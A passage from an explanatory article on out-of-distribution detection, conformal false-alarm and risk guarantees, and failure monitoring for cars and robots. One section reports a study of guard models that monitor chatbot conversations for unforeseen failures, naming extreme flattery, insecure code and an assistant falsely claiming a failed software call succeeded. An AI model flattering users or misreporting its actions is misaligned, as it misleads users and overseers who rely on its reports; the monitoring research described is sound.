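| NegLabel | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIPN | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| CoOp | 92.4 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

NegLabel was the best of nine methods on the usual sets and second to last on ImageNet-X. This fits its choice of names far from every ImageNet label, which help little in telling one dog breed from another. NegPrompt was the best on ImageNet-X and the worst on the wildlife pictures. CLIPN's lead on the hard sets is difficult to trust, because the familiar objects in SSB-hard could limit even a perfect detector to about 81% on the combined set.

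Changes in appearance lowered every method's score by between 4 and 7 points, but the ranking of the methods barely changed. Noda and colleagues conclude that methods trained on a few images lose more because they adapt to the look of those images. The evidence for this is weak. Those methods lost 5.9 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the others, and CLIPN, which uses no such images, lost the most.

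On the satellite pictures, all nine methods scored between 51% and 57%, barely better than chance, and CLIP named only about one in five of the familiar land uses correctly. On the wildlife pictures, CLIP named just 8% of the animals correctly at the familiar camera locations, yet MCM reached an AUROC of 76%. The OOD half of that test includes pictures with no animal in them, which may be easier to detect than an unfamiliar species, but the researchers report only the combined figure. Training on a few images raised CoOp's accuracy to 41% but lowered its AUROC to 71%.

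### Classes the model has already met

A CLIP-based detector may score high on plants or textures only because CLIP learned about them in pretraining. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this information leakage. OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), checked the pretraining data for copies of test images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) notes that this analysis detected no overlap that significantly helped CLIP on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark.

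Finding no copies of the test images in CLIP's pretraining data wouldn't show that Chinese signs are new to it, because it could have learned what they look like from thousands of other photographs. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) examined a small part of the pretraining data and found images similar to those in the robustness tests, which may explain some of CLIP's good results on those tests.

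Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is for. If OOD means "not on the list", the model's previous knowledge of posters is an advantage that the car would also have in use. But the result gives little evidence of how the detector would handle inputs that are also new to the model, such as a sign that a government introduces next year. The survey of CLIP-like models recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides or satellite pictures, that are less likely to overlap with web data.

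Results on medical images are mixed. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adapted a vision-language model to three medical datasets. At the FPR95 threshold, its full method missed 38% of OOD images on a set of bowel-tissue slides and 74% on a set covering 40 skin diseases. It also identified familiar classes more accurately on the slides (98%) than on the skin diseases (73%). *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested general and specialised medical models and improved detection by arranging the text prompts in a hierarchy.

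The wording around the labels also affects detection on ordinary photographs. Ming and colleagues averaged over five sentences, including "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", and lowered MCM's FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2%. Using 80 sentences was slightly worse than using five. For the sign reader, "no entry" and "red disc with a white bar" describe the same sign but have different embeddings, so a developer who edits the list should also set the threshold again.

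### Unfamiliar text and multimodal assistants

Large language models raise the same question about what counts as in-distribution, and researchers answer it in different ways. One common score is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text $u$ of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words):

$$\text{perplexity}(u)=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

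*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested a model whose training text is public and found that perplexity closely tracked how often similar word sequences occurred in that text. However, perplexity is not a reliable detector. *AP-OOD* (2026) treated the whole pretraining corpus of a small language model as in-distribution. Perplexity separated Twitter posts from that corpus with an AUROC of 99%, but did no better than chance (48%) on a collection of reports.

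A more practical use is to check whether a safety filter can handle a conversation. Companies run these filters, called guard models, alongside chatbots to flag harmful exchanges. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies how guard models handle unforeseen kinds of failure. Commercial filters have already been trained on huge collections of known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. These included extreme flattery, insecure code, and an assistant claiming that a failed software call succeeded. The researchers accept that the underlying models' pretraining data included such failures, but argue that a filter learns what counts as unsafe in later training, which they controlled.

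The guard model alone caught 39% of the unsafe conversations at a low false-alarm rate. Adding two detectors, one based on perplexity and one on Mahalanobis distance, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than switching to a guard model 20 times the size. The combined monitor still missed more than half of the unsafe conversations. The researchers also warn that unusual conversations can be harmless, and suggest adding the harmless ones to the training data once a person has checked them.

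Incidental differences can inflate results on text, as they do on images. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a detector that separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When he compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. The tests used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger models, but the comparison is easy enough to repeat on any of them.

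*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether multimodal assistants can tell if an image contains a named object. Many of the images are street scenes. An object counts as OOD if CLIP-like models match it poorly with its own name. GPT-4o answered 92% of questions correctly for ordinary objects and 65% for objects that two such models both matched poorly, where guessing would give 50%. Newer assistants may do better. The objects belong to common categories, so many may just be small or partly hidden, but a car still needs to detect a partly hidden pedestrian, whether or not the pedestrian is called OOD.

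### How much a larger model helps

Increasing model size alone has reduced these detectors' errors only slightly. Moving from the base to the large version of CLIP cut MCM's missed OOD images by about a tenth, though MCM did slightly worse on textures. The same change lowered NegLabel's FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.8%. Changing the detection method helped more. On the base version, NegLabel missed about 40% fewer OOD images than MCM. Li and colleagues saw a larger gain on ImageNet-OOD, but they compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer that had also been trained on far more varied data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the source of CLIP's training data affected detection more than the amount, and that fine-tuning sometimes made detection worse.

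A CLIP-based monitor in the car would probably reject most posters and shop signs, because they are common objects with everyday names. A foreign sign that resembles a European one is more like the dog breeds in ImageNet-X. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image from that benchmark, even the best method ranked the familiar one as more unfamiliar about one time in five.

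## Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate

Developers usually set a detector's threshold on held-out familiar data. Conformal anomaly detection sets it with a proven upper limit on the false-alarm rate for new inputs. The limit holds for any score, network or data distribution, provided that new familiar inputs are exchangeable with the held-out data. The method doesn't limit how often the detector misses unfamiliar inputs.

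### From a score to a p-value

The developer first trains the classifier and fixes the formula for the score. A calibration set of $n$ further familiar inputs, none of them used in training, then supplies the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 calibration signs score at least as high as the new sign, $p=13/1000=0.013$. The detector raises an alarm when $p\le\alpha$, so it flags this sign at $\alpha=0.05$ and accepts it at $\alpha=0.01$. This $p$ is not the probability that the sign is familiar, because that probability also depends on how common unfamiliar signs are.

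The 1s in the formula count the new input. Without them, an input that scored above the whole calibration set would get $p=0$ and cause an alarm at any level, although a familiar input scores that high about once in $n+1$ times. With the 1s, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with 99 calibration signs can never raise an alarm at $\alpha=0.005$.

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to two papers by Laxhammar and Falkman. The 2011 version recomputed the score of every training example for each new input, which is too slow for a neural network. The 2015 version introduced the separate calibration set, whose scores the developer computes only once.

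### Why the bound holds

A list of random inputs is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but the frames of a video usually aren't, because each frame resembles the one before it.

For the proof, we put the new score and the $n$ calibration scores into one list. For each score in the list, let $R$ be the number of scores at least as high, including itself. The p-value of the new input is $R/(n+1)$, using the new score's $R$, and the detector raises an alarm exactly when this $R\le k$, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

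At most $k$ scores in the list can have $R\le k$. To see this, take the lowest score that does. All the others with $R\le k$ are at least as high, so they are among the scores that its own $R$ counts, and there are at most $k$ of those. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ places in the list. Therefore

$$\Pr(p\le\alpha)\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With $n=999$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a familiar sign causes an alarm only if its score is among the 50 highest of 1,000. Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate.

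### An average over calibration sets

The probability in this proof covers the draw of the calibration set as well as the new sign. A developer has only one calibration set, which may happen to contain too few high scores or too many. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, cite an exact result for this case. If the scores are continuous, the false-alarm rate for one calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For $n=999$ and $\alpha=0.05$, its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is

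$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1001}}\approx0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. About 19 in 20 calibration sets would give a true rate between 3.7% and 6.4%.

Stricter false-alarm levels need more calibration data, because the relative spread of the true rate depends on $n\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs and $\alpha$ is the level. With 1,600 calibration inputs and a level of 1%, Bates and colleagues consider it quite possible that the true rate exceeds 1.5%.

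A developer who wants assurance for one particular calibration set can use a lower level. With $n=999$, an alarm at $p\le0.041$ keeps the true rate below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to give this kind of assurance at all levels simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% assurance, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The adjustment therefore lets through some unfamiliar inputs that would otherwise have caused an alarm.

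The bound also holds only on average across the conditions in the calibration data. In the earlier example, rain raised the scores of familiar signs. If half the calibration signs are wet, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.48, which gives a rate of 0.3% on dry signs and 10% on wet ones. If all the calibration signs are dry, the bound doesn't apply to wet signs. Reweighting the calibration data can correct for some such shifts.

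Ageing equipment can also break exchangeability. The causes of covariate shift that Hodge and colleagues list include blurred camera images and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate more. A calibration set from new cars may therefore not represent the same cars several years later.

### No limit on misses

The proof covers only familiar inputs. A detector that scored inputs at random would also keep its false-alarm rate at 5%, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

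How much any detector can catch depends on how far the two sources of data differ. The total variation distance between the familiar source $P$ and the unfamiliar source $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. With a given calibration set, the detector flags some set of inputs $A$, and by definition $Q(A)\le P(A)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Averaged over calibration sets, $P(A)$ is the false-alarm rate, which is at most $\alpha$. So

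$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{OOD})\le\alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the distance is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, a conformal detector can catch at most 35% of the unfamiliar inputs on average, and one with a bad score may catch far fewer.

The same argument applies to the score distributions, where the distance can only be the same or smaller. In the rain example, the clear-weather scores of familiar and foreign signs have a total variation distance of 0.866, so the detector can catch at most 91.6% of foreign signs at $\alpha=0.05$. It caught about 91.2%, so a better threshold could hardly have helped. For the "30t" weight limit, if the network ignores the "t", the detector flags the sign only as often as an ordinary 30 sign, however large the calibration set is.

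The results for iDECODe show how much the share of misses can vary under the same false-alarm bound. Its score comes from a network trained to recognise how an image has been transformed, for instance by rotation or stretching. The network should do this well on familiar images and worse on others. iDECODe applies several random transformations to each image and adds up the network's errors. Because it draws the transformations in the same way for calibration images and new images, the scores remain exchangeable.

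With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, five transformations and a 10% false-alarm rate, iDECODe detected 94% of house numbers, 64% of LSUN scenes and 49% of CIFAR-100 images. The conformal step did not improve detection. With a single transformation, iDECODe detected 43.8% of the CIFAR-100 images whether it used the raw score or the p-value. This is expected, because the p-value depends only on the rank of the score.

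Traffic signs might need other transformations. A "no entry" sign looks the same upside down, so a network can't detect a 180-degree rotation. The false-alarm bound would still hold, because the calibration set also contains "no entry" signs, but their high scores would raise the threshold, and the detector would miss more unfamiliar signs.

### Testing many inputs together

A manufacturer may want to search thousands of images from its cars for unfamiliar signs. The p-values for these images all use the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new image gets a smaller p-value.

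The p-values of any two familiar inputs have a correlation of only $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs, but the effect accumulates when many p-values are combined. Bates and colleagues examine Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. In large samples, with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time at a nominal error rate of 5%. They derive a correction that restores the intended rate.

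The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which flags individual inputs, needs no correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. For five signs with p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits at $\alpha=0.05$ are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three.

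Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, at or below $\alpha$. The false-alarm rate is a different quantity, although the iDECODe paper uses the abbreviation FDR for it. A low false discovery rate prevents nearly all alarms from being false when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

The procedure needs a large calibration set or many outliers. For 10,000 signs and $\alpha=0.05$, flagging a single sign requires a p-value of 0.000005, which takes at least 199,999 calibration signs. With 999 calibration signs, the smallest p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless it can flag at least 200 signs at once. The procedure also needs all the p-values together, so it suits a later search through recordings better than a decision on the road. The proof assumes that the familiar inputs are independent, which rules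 out using many frames of the same sign.

### Why video frames break the guarantee

Repeated frames of the same signs make a calibration set look larger than it is, just as they do with a test set. Suppose a calibration set has 100 frames of each of ten familiar signs, and all frames of a sign have the same score. At $\alpha=0.05$, the detector raises an alarm only if fewer than 50 of the 1,000 frames score at least as high as the new one. Because each calibration sign contributes 100 equal scores, the new sign must score higher than all ten. This happens with probability 1/11, so the false-alarm rate is 9.1% instead of 5%.

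One fix is to use only one frame per sign. With the ten signs, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/11, so the detector raises no alarm at the 5% level and the developer can see that the calibration set is too small. Even separate signs may not be exchangeable if they come from a few drives, because signs from the same drive are recorded with the same camera and in similar weather.

A monitor has to make a decision on every frame, so at 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 5,400 false alarms per hour. Combining evidence over time can reduce this number, but the usual formulas assume that the p-values are independent.

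### Martingale alarms in simulated driving

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined p-values with a martingale. This works like a gambler's capital in a fair game, where the bets pay off when p-values are small. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$:

$$M_N^{\varepsilon}=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon\,p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

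For $\varepsilon=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each factor averages 1, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$. Reaching 100 would then be good evidence that the inputs have changed. Cai and Koutsoukos average the capital over all values of $\varepsilon$, so they don't have to choose one.

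Successive frames in a camera stream are correlated, so the martingale keeps growing even on familiar inputs. One proposed fix is to compute it over a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames, assuming that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise and are therefore roughly exchangeable.

This stops the capital from growing indefinitely but does not restore the guarantee. Ten nearly identical frames have nearly identical p-values. A familiar scene has a p-value of 0.1 or less in about one case in ten, and ten p-values of 0.1 multiply the capital by $(0.5/\sqrt{0.1})^{10}\approx98$. If the p-values were independent, the probability of the capital reaching 98 would be about 1% at most, but here it is about 10%.

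Cai and Koutsoukos tried two scores. The first, used with the sliding window, comes from a network that maps familiar images close to a central point, and the score is the squared distance from that point. The second uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce several slightly different reconstructions of one image. Each reconstruction error gives a p-value, so a martingale can be computed from a single frame. A running sum then adds the martingale's logarithm at each frame, minus a fixed amount.

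The researchers treat the reconstructions as exchangeable and their p-values as independent, but an image that is hard to reconstruct will usually produce several small p-values. In one of their examples, the p-values fell and the martingale rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, although the drive was in-distribution.

They tested both versions on a simulated emergency brake. A car approached a stationary vehicle from about 100 metres at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The training images had a rain setting of 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In 92 of the 200 test drives, the rain rose above 20. In one of these drives, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The average error in ordinary tests was 0.56 metres.

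| Detector | False alarms, 108 familiar drives | Missed, 92 rainy drives | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.0 s |
| Distance from centre | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.6 to 1.0 s |

The ranges cover six settings of each detector. At its initial speed, the car would travel between 15 and 29 metres during the delay. The researchers searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, so the low false-alarm counts do not come from the conformal bound. They don't mention using separate drives for this search. Even if they did use separate drives, zero false alarms in 108 drives would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per drive, at 95% confidence.

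The distance-based detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame. With 20 reconstructions, the autoencoder took 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

In another experiment, lines painted on the road misled a simulated self-driving car. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacks, of which 69 caused a crash. They could not distinguish the attacks that succeeded from those that failed.

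### Scoring windows of frames

Some changes are invisible in single frames. If a camera freezes, each image looks normal, but the sequence does not. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea behind iDECODe to windows of 16 frames. Its network learns to recognise whether a window has been sped up to double speed, shuffled, reversed in full or by half, or left unchanged. A high error suggests that the window is unfamiliar.

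To make the calibration data independent, CODiT picks one random window from each calibration drive. It repeats this for each of, say, 20 randomly chosen transformations and gets 20 p-values for the new window. Fisher's method combines them:

$$p_{\text{comb}}=t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\log t)^i}{i!},\qquad t=p_1p_2\cdots p_n,$$

where $n$ is now the number of p-values. Two p-values of 0.05 give $t=0.0025$ and a combined value of about 0.017.

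Choosing one window per drive is a sensible fix, but the proof of the false-alarm bound also assumes that the $n$ p-values are independent. They all describe the same window and use the same calibration drives, so a familiar window that is hard to classify may get many small p-values. If all 20 p-values were always equal, Fisher's method at the 5% level would raise an alarm whenever they fell below 0.25, so the false-alarm rate would be 25%. The real dependence is probably weaker.

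Kaur and colleagues report that the measured false-alarm rate matched the chosen level on average. However, this test used five p-values and about 862 overlapping windows from the calibration drives, while the proof uses one window per drive. They also acknowledge that a guarantee for a whole sequence would require a new calibration set for every input, which is impractical in real time.

CODiT was trained on 20 simulated drives in clear weather and calibrated on 13 more. On test drives with weather added by software, its AUROC was 99.7% for fog, 98.9% for night and 96.7% for snow, compared with 86.1%, 75.1% and 95.9% for an earlier detector based on the apparent motion between frames. CODiT also outperformed that detector on frozen cameras and on real videos of skidding cars.

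### Failure detection for robots

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. It often learns by imitating human demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, so an attempt that is about to fail should look unfamiliar. Conformal methods suit whole attempts, called rollouts, better than individual frames, because separate rollouts of the same task can be exchangeable even though the frames within each one are not.

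The simplest method takes the highest score in each successful calibration rollout and sets the threshold from those maxima. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets it at their 90th percentile, separately for each task. A new successful rollout then has roughly a 10% chance of causing any alarm, however many frames it contains. According to the paper, a detector can have a short detection time without being useful, for example if it raises an alarm at the start of every rollout.

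A constant threshold must allow for the most difficult phase of the task, which makes it too lenient for the rest. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold vary with time in their method FAIL-Detect. They use one group of successful rollouts to find the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a scale $\sigma_t$. For each rollout in a second group, they compute the largest scaled deviation above the average,

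$$D_j=\max_t\frac{s_j(t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

and take roughly the 95th percentile of these values as the width $h$. An alarm occurs when the score exceeds $\mu_t+h\sigma_t$. If the new rollout is exchangeable with those in the second group, the probability that a successful rollout ever crosses this line should be at most about 5%.

Their best score comes from a network that transforms familiar observations into random noise with a standard normal distribution. Unfamiliar observations should end up far from the centre of this distribution, so the score is an observation's squared distance from the centre. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step, while a competing method that samples 256 possible action sequences took 1.45 seconds.

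Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To make the tasks harder, they pulled the towel during folding, started with it crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or gave the robot a green towel for the spill when it had trained only with white and grey ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, was about 74%, where guessing would give 50%. This figure uses the best score in each setting, which a user would not know in advance. It is also imprecise because each test had only 20 or 50 rollouts.

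Five of the eight hardware configurations had too few calibration rollouts to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Between 12 and 23 successful rollouts determined the width of each band, but a 5% level requires at least 19, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ rollouts is $1/(n+1)$. With 12 rollouts, even a band wide enough to contain all of them guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/13, or 7.7%.

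Changed conditions caused a larger problem, because a detector using the band calibrated under the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful rollout. In these rollouts, the robot often completed the task slowly or with jerky movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures, which would make some of the false alarms correct. Recalibrating the band with successful rollouts from the new conditions worked better, but this requires knowing those conditions in advance and collecting successes in them. In simulation, the original band still worked well after a 10 cm camera shift, so the effect depends on how much the change disturbs the policy.

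Even with a well-calibrated threshold, a single score may respond to only some kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses separate detectors for erratic movement and for consistent movement that makes no progress on the task. According to the paper, these two categories may not cover every failure. The detectors also recognise failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

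For the car, the closest equivalent to a rollout is a whole drive. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of familiar drives cause any false alarm would require at least 99 calibration drives, and they would have to cover the roads and weather of later drives.

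## Guaranteeing the error rate of accepted predictions

A limit on false alarms doesn't tell a driver how often an accepted sign reading is wrong. That quantity is the selective risk, the error rate among the predictions that the monitor accepts. For a classifier $f$, a score $s$ and a threshold $t$, the selective risk $R$ and the coverage $\varphi$, which is the share of inputs accepted, are

$$R(t)=\Pr[f(x)\neq y\mid s(x)\le t],\qquad \varphi(t)=\Pr[s(x)\le t].$$

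Suppose the monitor accepts 2,000 of 2,500 calibration signs, and the classifier misreads 10 of those 2,000. The measured coverage is 80% and the measured selective risk is 0.5%. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. A developer could limit the false-alarm rate knowing only that the calibration signs were familiar, but limiting the selective risk also requires the correct label of every accepted sign.

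### From ten errors to an upper limit

If the true selective risk is $b$ and the $n$ accepted signs are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. After observing $k$ errors, the developer looks for the value of $b$ at which so few errors would be just barely plausible:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

For 10 errors in 2,000 and $\delta=0.05$, the solution is about 0.85%. If the true risk were higher than that, 10 or fewer errors would occur in less than 5% of calibration sets, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.85%. More data bring this limit closer to the measured rate. For 100 errors in 20,000, which is also a measured rate of 0.5%, the limit is 0.59%.

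This calculation assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the errors. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most favourable will sometimes pick one that did well by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) allows for this in a procedure that searches for the threshold. The developer sorts the $m$ calibration inputs by score and starts near the middle of the list. Each step counts the errors among the accepted inputs and computes the binomial limit. If the limit is below the target, the next threshold is looser; otherwise it is stricter. The search halves the range each time, so it takes $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps. Each step uses an equal share of $\delta$, which keeps the probability that any of the limits is wrong below $\delta$. With 2,500 signs there are 12 steps, and the limit for 10 errors in 2,000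 rises from 0.85% to about 1.1%.

The procedure works with any score. A bad score doesn't invalidate the limit, but it forces the monitor to reject more inputs. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the softmax score left an error rate of 10%, while Monte Carlo dropout left more than 20%. These are some of the softmax results on separate test images:

| Dataset and network | Target | Error rate of accepted images | Coverage |
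|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.1% | 45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |

The paper claims 99.9% confidence for its error limits, but the printed limits are too low for that. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the reported figures amount to 31 errors among about 3,911 accepted calibration images. The paper's own equation, with $\delta=0.001$ divided over the 13 search steps, gives a limit of about 1.5%. The printed limit of 0.99% corresponds to a confidence of only about 88%, even without allowing for the search. The error rates on the test images did stay below the printed limits, but a threshold with 99.9% confidence would have accepted fewer images.

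### Learn then Test

To choose a threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each candidate against the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds the target $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. A small p-value is grounds to reject the hypothesis and certify that the threshold meets the target.

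Here are invented results for four thresholds that a developer fixed in advance, with a target of 1%:

| Threshold | Accepted signs | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 1,000 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Second | 2,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| Third | 2,200 | 13 | 0.027 |
| Loosest | 2,300 | 17 | 0.12 |

The simplest way to allow for four tests is the Bonferroni correction, which compares each p-value with $0.05/4=0.0125$ and here certifies the first two thresholds. Fixed sequence testing goes through the thresholds in a planned order, here from strict to loose, compares each p-value with the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. It certifies the first three thresholds, so the monitor can accept 2,200 signs instead of 2,000. Fixed sequence testing needs no correction because it can certify a threshold whose true risk is too high only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test,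 and the probability of that is at most 5%. The developer must choose the order without looking at the calibration data.

The same approach can limit several risks at once. In one experiment, researchers combined an ODIN detector with a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned a set of possible labels. They limited the false-alarm rate to 5% and the share of accepted images whose set lacked the correct label to 1%, with 90% confidence that both limits held. The detector also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 ImageNet images shrunk to match CIFAR-10. The guarantee does not cover this detection rate, and shrinking can leave noise that makes images easier to detect.

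### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal method from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size up to a maximum $B$. Let $\lambda$ be the strictness of the monitor and $L_i(\lambda)$ the loss on calibration input $i$. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

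The extra $B$ is the worst possible loss, which the new input might have. If the inputs are exchangeable and no loss increases with $\lambda$, the expected loss on the new input is at most $\alpha$.

Selective risk does not fit this condition, because its denominator changes with the threshold. Rejecting correctly read signs raises the error rate of the rest. A developer can instead count a loss of 1 when the monitor accepts a misread sign and 0 otherwise. This loss never rises as the monitor becomes stricter. With 2,500 calibration signs and $\alpha=0.5\%$, the monitor may accept at most 11 misread signs, since $12/2501$ is below 0.5% and $13/2501$ is above it. The result limits accepted errors as a share of all incoming signs, including those the monitor rejects. The losses can also reflect severity, for example 1 for reading 30 as 80 and 0.1 for a harmless confusion.

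Like the false-alarm bound, this guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the error rate will exceed the target for many individual sets. In one test, researchers limited the share of each bowel polyp that an image model failed to mark. With a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits were above 10%. The binomial limit and *Learn then Test* avoid this by giving a confidence level for the developer's one calibration set.

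If the loss can rise as the monitor becomes stricter, the 2022 method may fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to $B$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) address this case.

### A few unfamiliar signs

All these guarantees assume that inputs in use come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose the monitor meets its limit of 0.85%, but on a new route 2% of the signs it accepts are OOD, and the classifier misreads 60% of those. With $\rho$ as the OOD share of accepted inputs, the error rate is

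$$R_{\text{field}}=(1-\rho)R_{\text{in}}+\rho R_{\text{OOD}}=0.98\times0.5\%+0.02\times60\%\approx1.7\%.$$

This error rate is twice the limit, although the developer made no mistake in the calculation. Unfamiliar signs make up 2% of accepted signs if, for instance, about 3% of incoming signs are unfamiliar and the monitor accepts half of those and 80% of the familiar ones. A share of only 0.6% among accepted signs would push the error rate past the limit. A larger calibration set from the old source would widen the gap, because the stated limit would fall towards 0.5% while the error rate on the route stayed at 1.7%.

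Researchers have proposed correcting the guarantee for changes that the developer can describe and allowing a margin for changes of limited size. Other proposed methods monitor for changes as they happen.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If the new conditions contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, the developer can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the likelihood ratio

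$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{field}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}.$$

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 accepted calibration signs stood in clear air and 100 in fog, with five errors in each group. On the new route, half of the accepted signs stand in fog. Each clear sign then gets a weight of $0.50/0.95\approx0.53$ and each foggy one a weight of $0.50/0.05=10$. The weighted error rate is

$$\frac{5\times0.53+5\times10}{1900\times0.53+100\times10}\approx2.6\%,$$

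about five times the unweighted 0.5%. The estimate also becomes less precise, because it depends mainly on 100 signs. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which gives 380 here instead of 2,000.

For conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues include the weight of the new input as well. The monitor uses the loosest setting for which

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)L_i(\lambda)+w(x)B}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha.$$

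The method assumes that the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same, and that every kind of input on the new route has some probability of appearing in the calibration source. If the calibration source never produces foreign signs, their weight is infinite. With exact weights this would be safe, because the left-hand side would approach $B$ and the monitor would reject the sign. But a developer has to estimate the weights, and the calibration set has no examples of foreign signs to show how the classifier performs on them.

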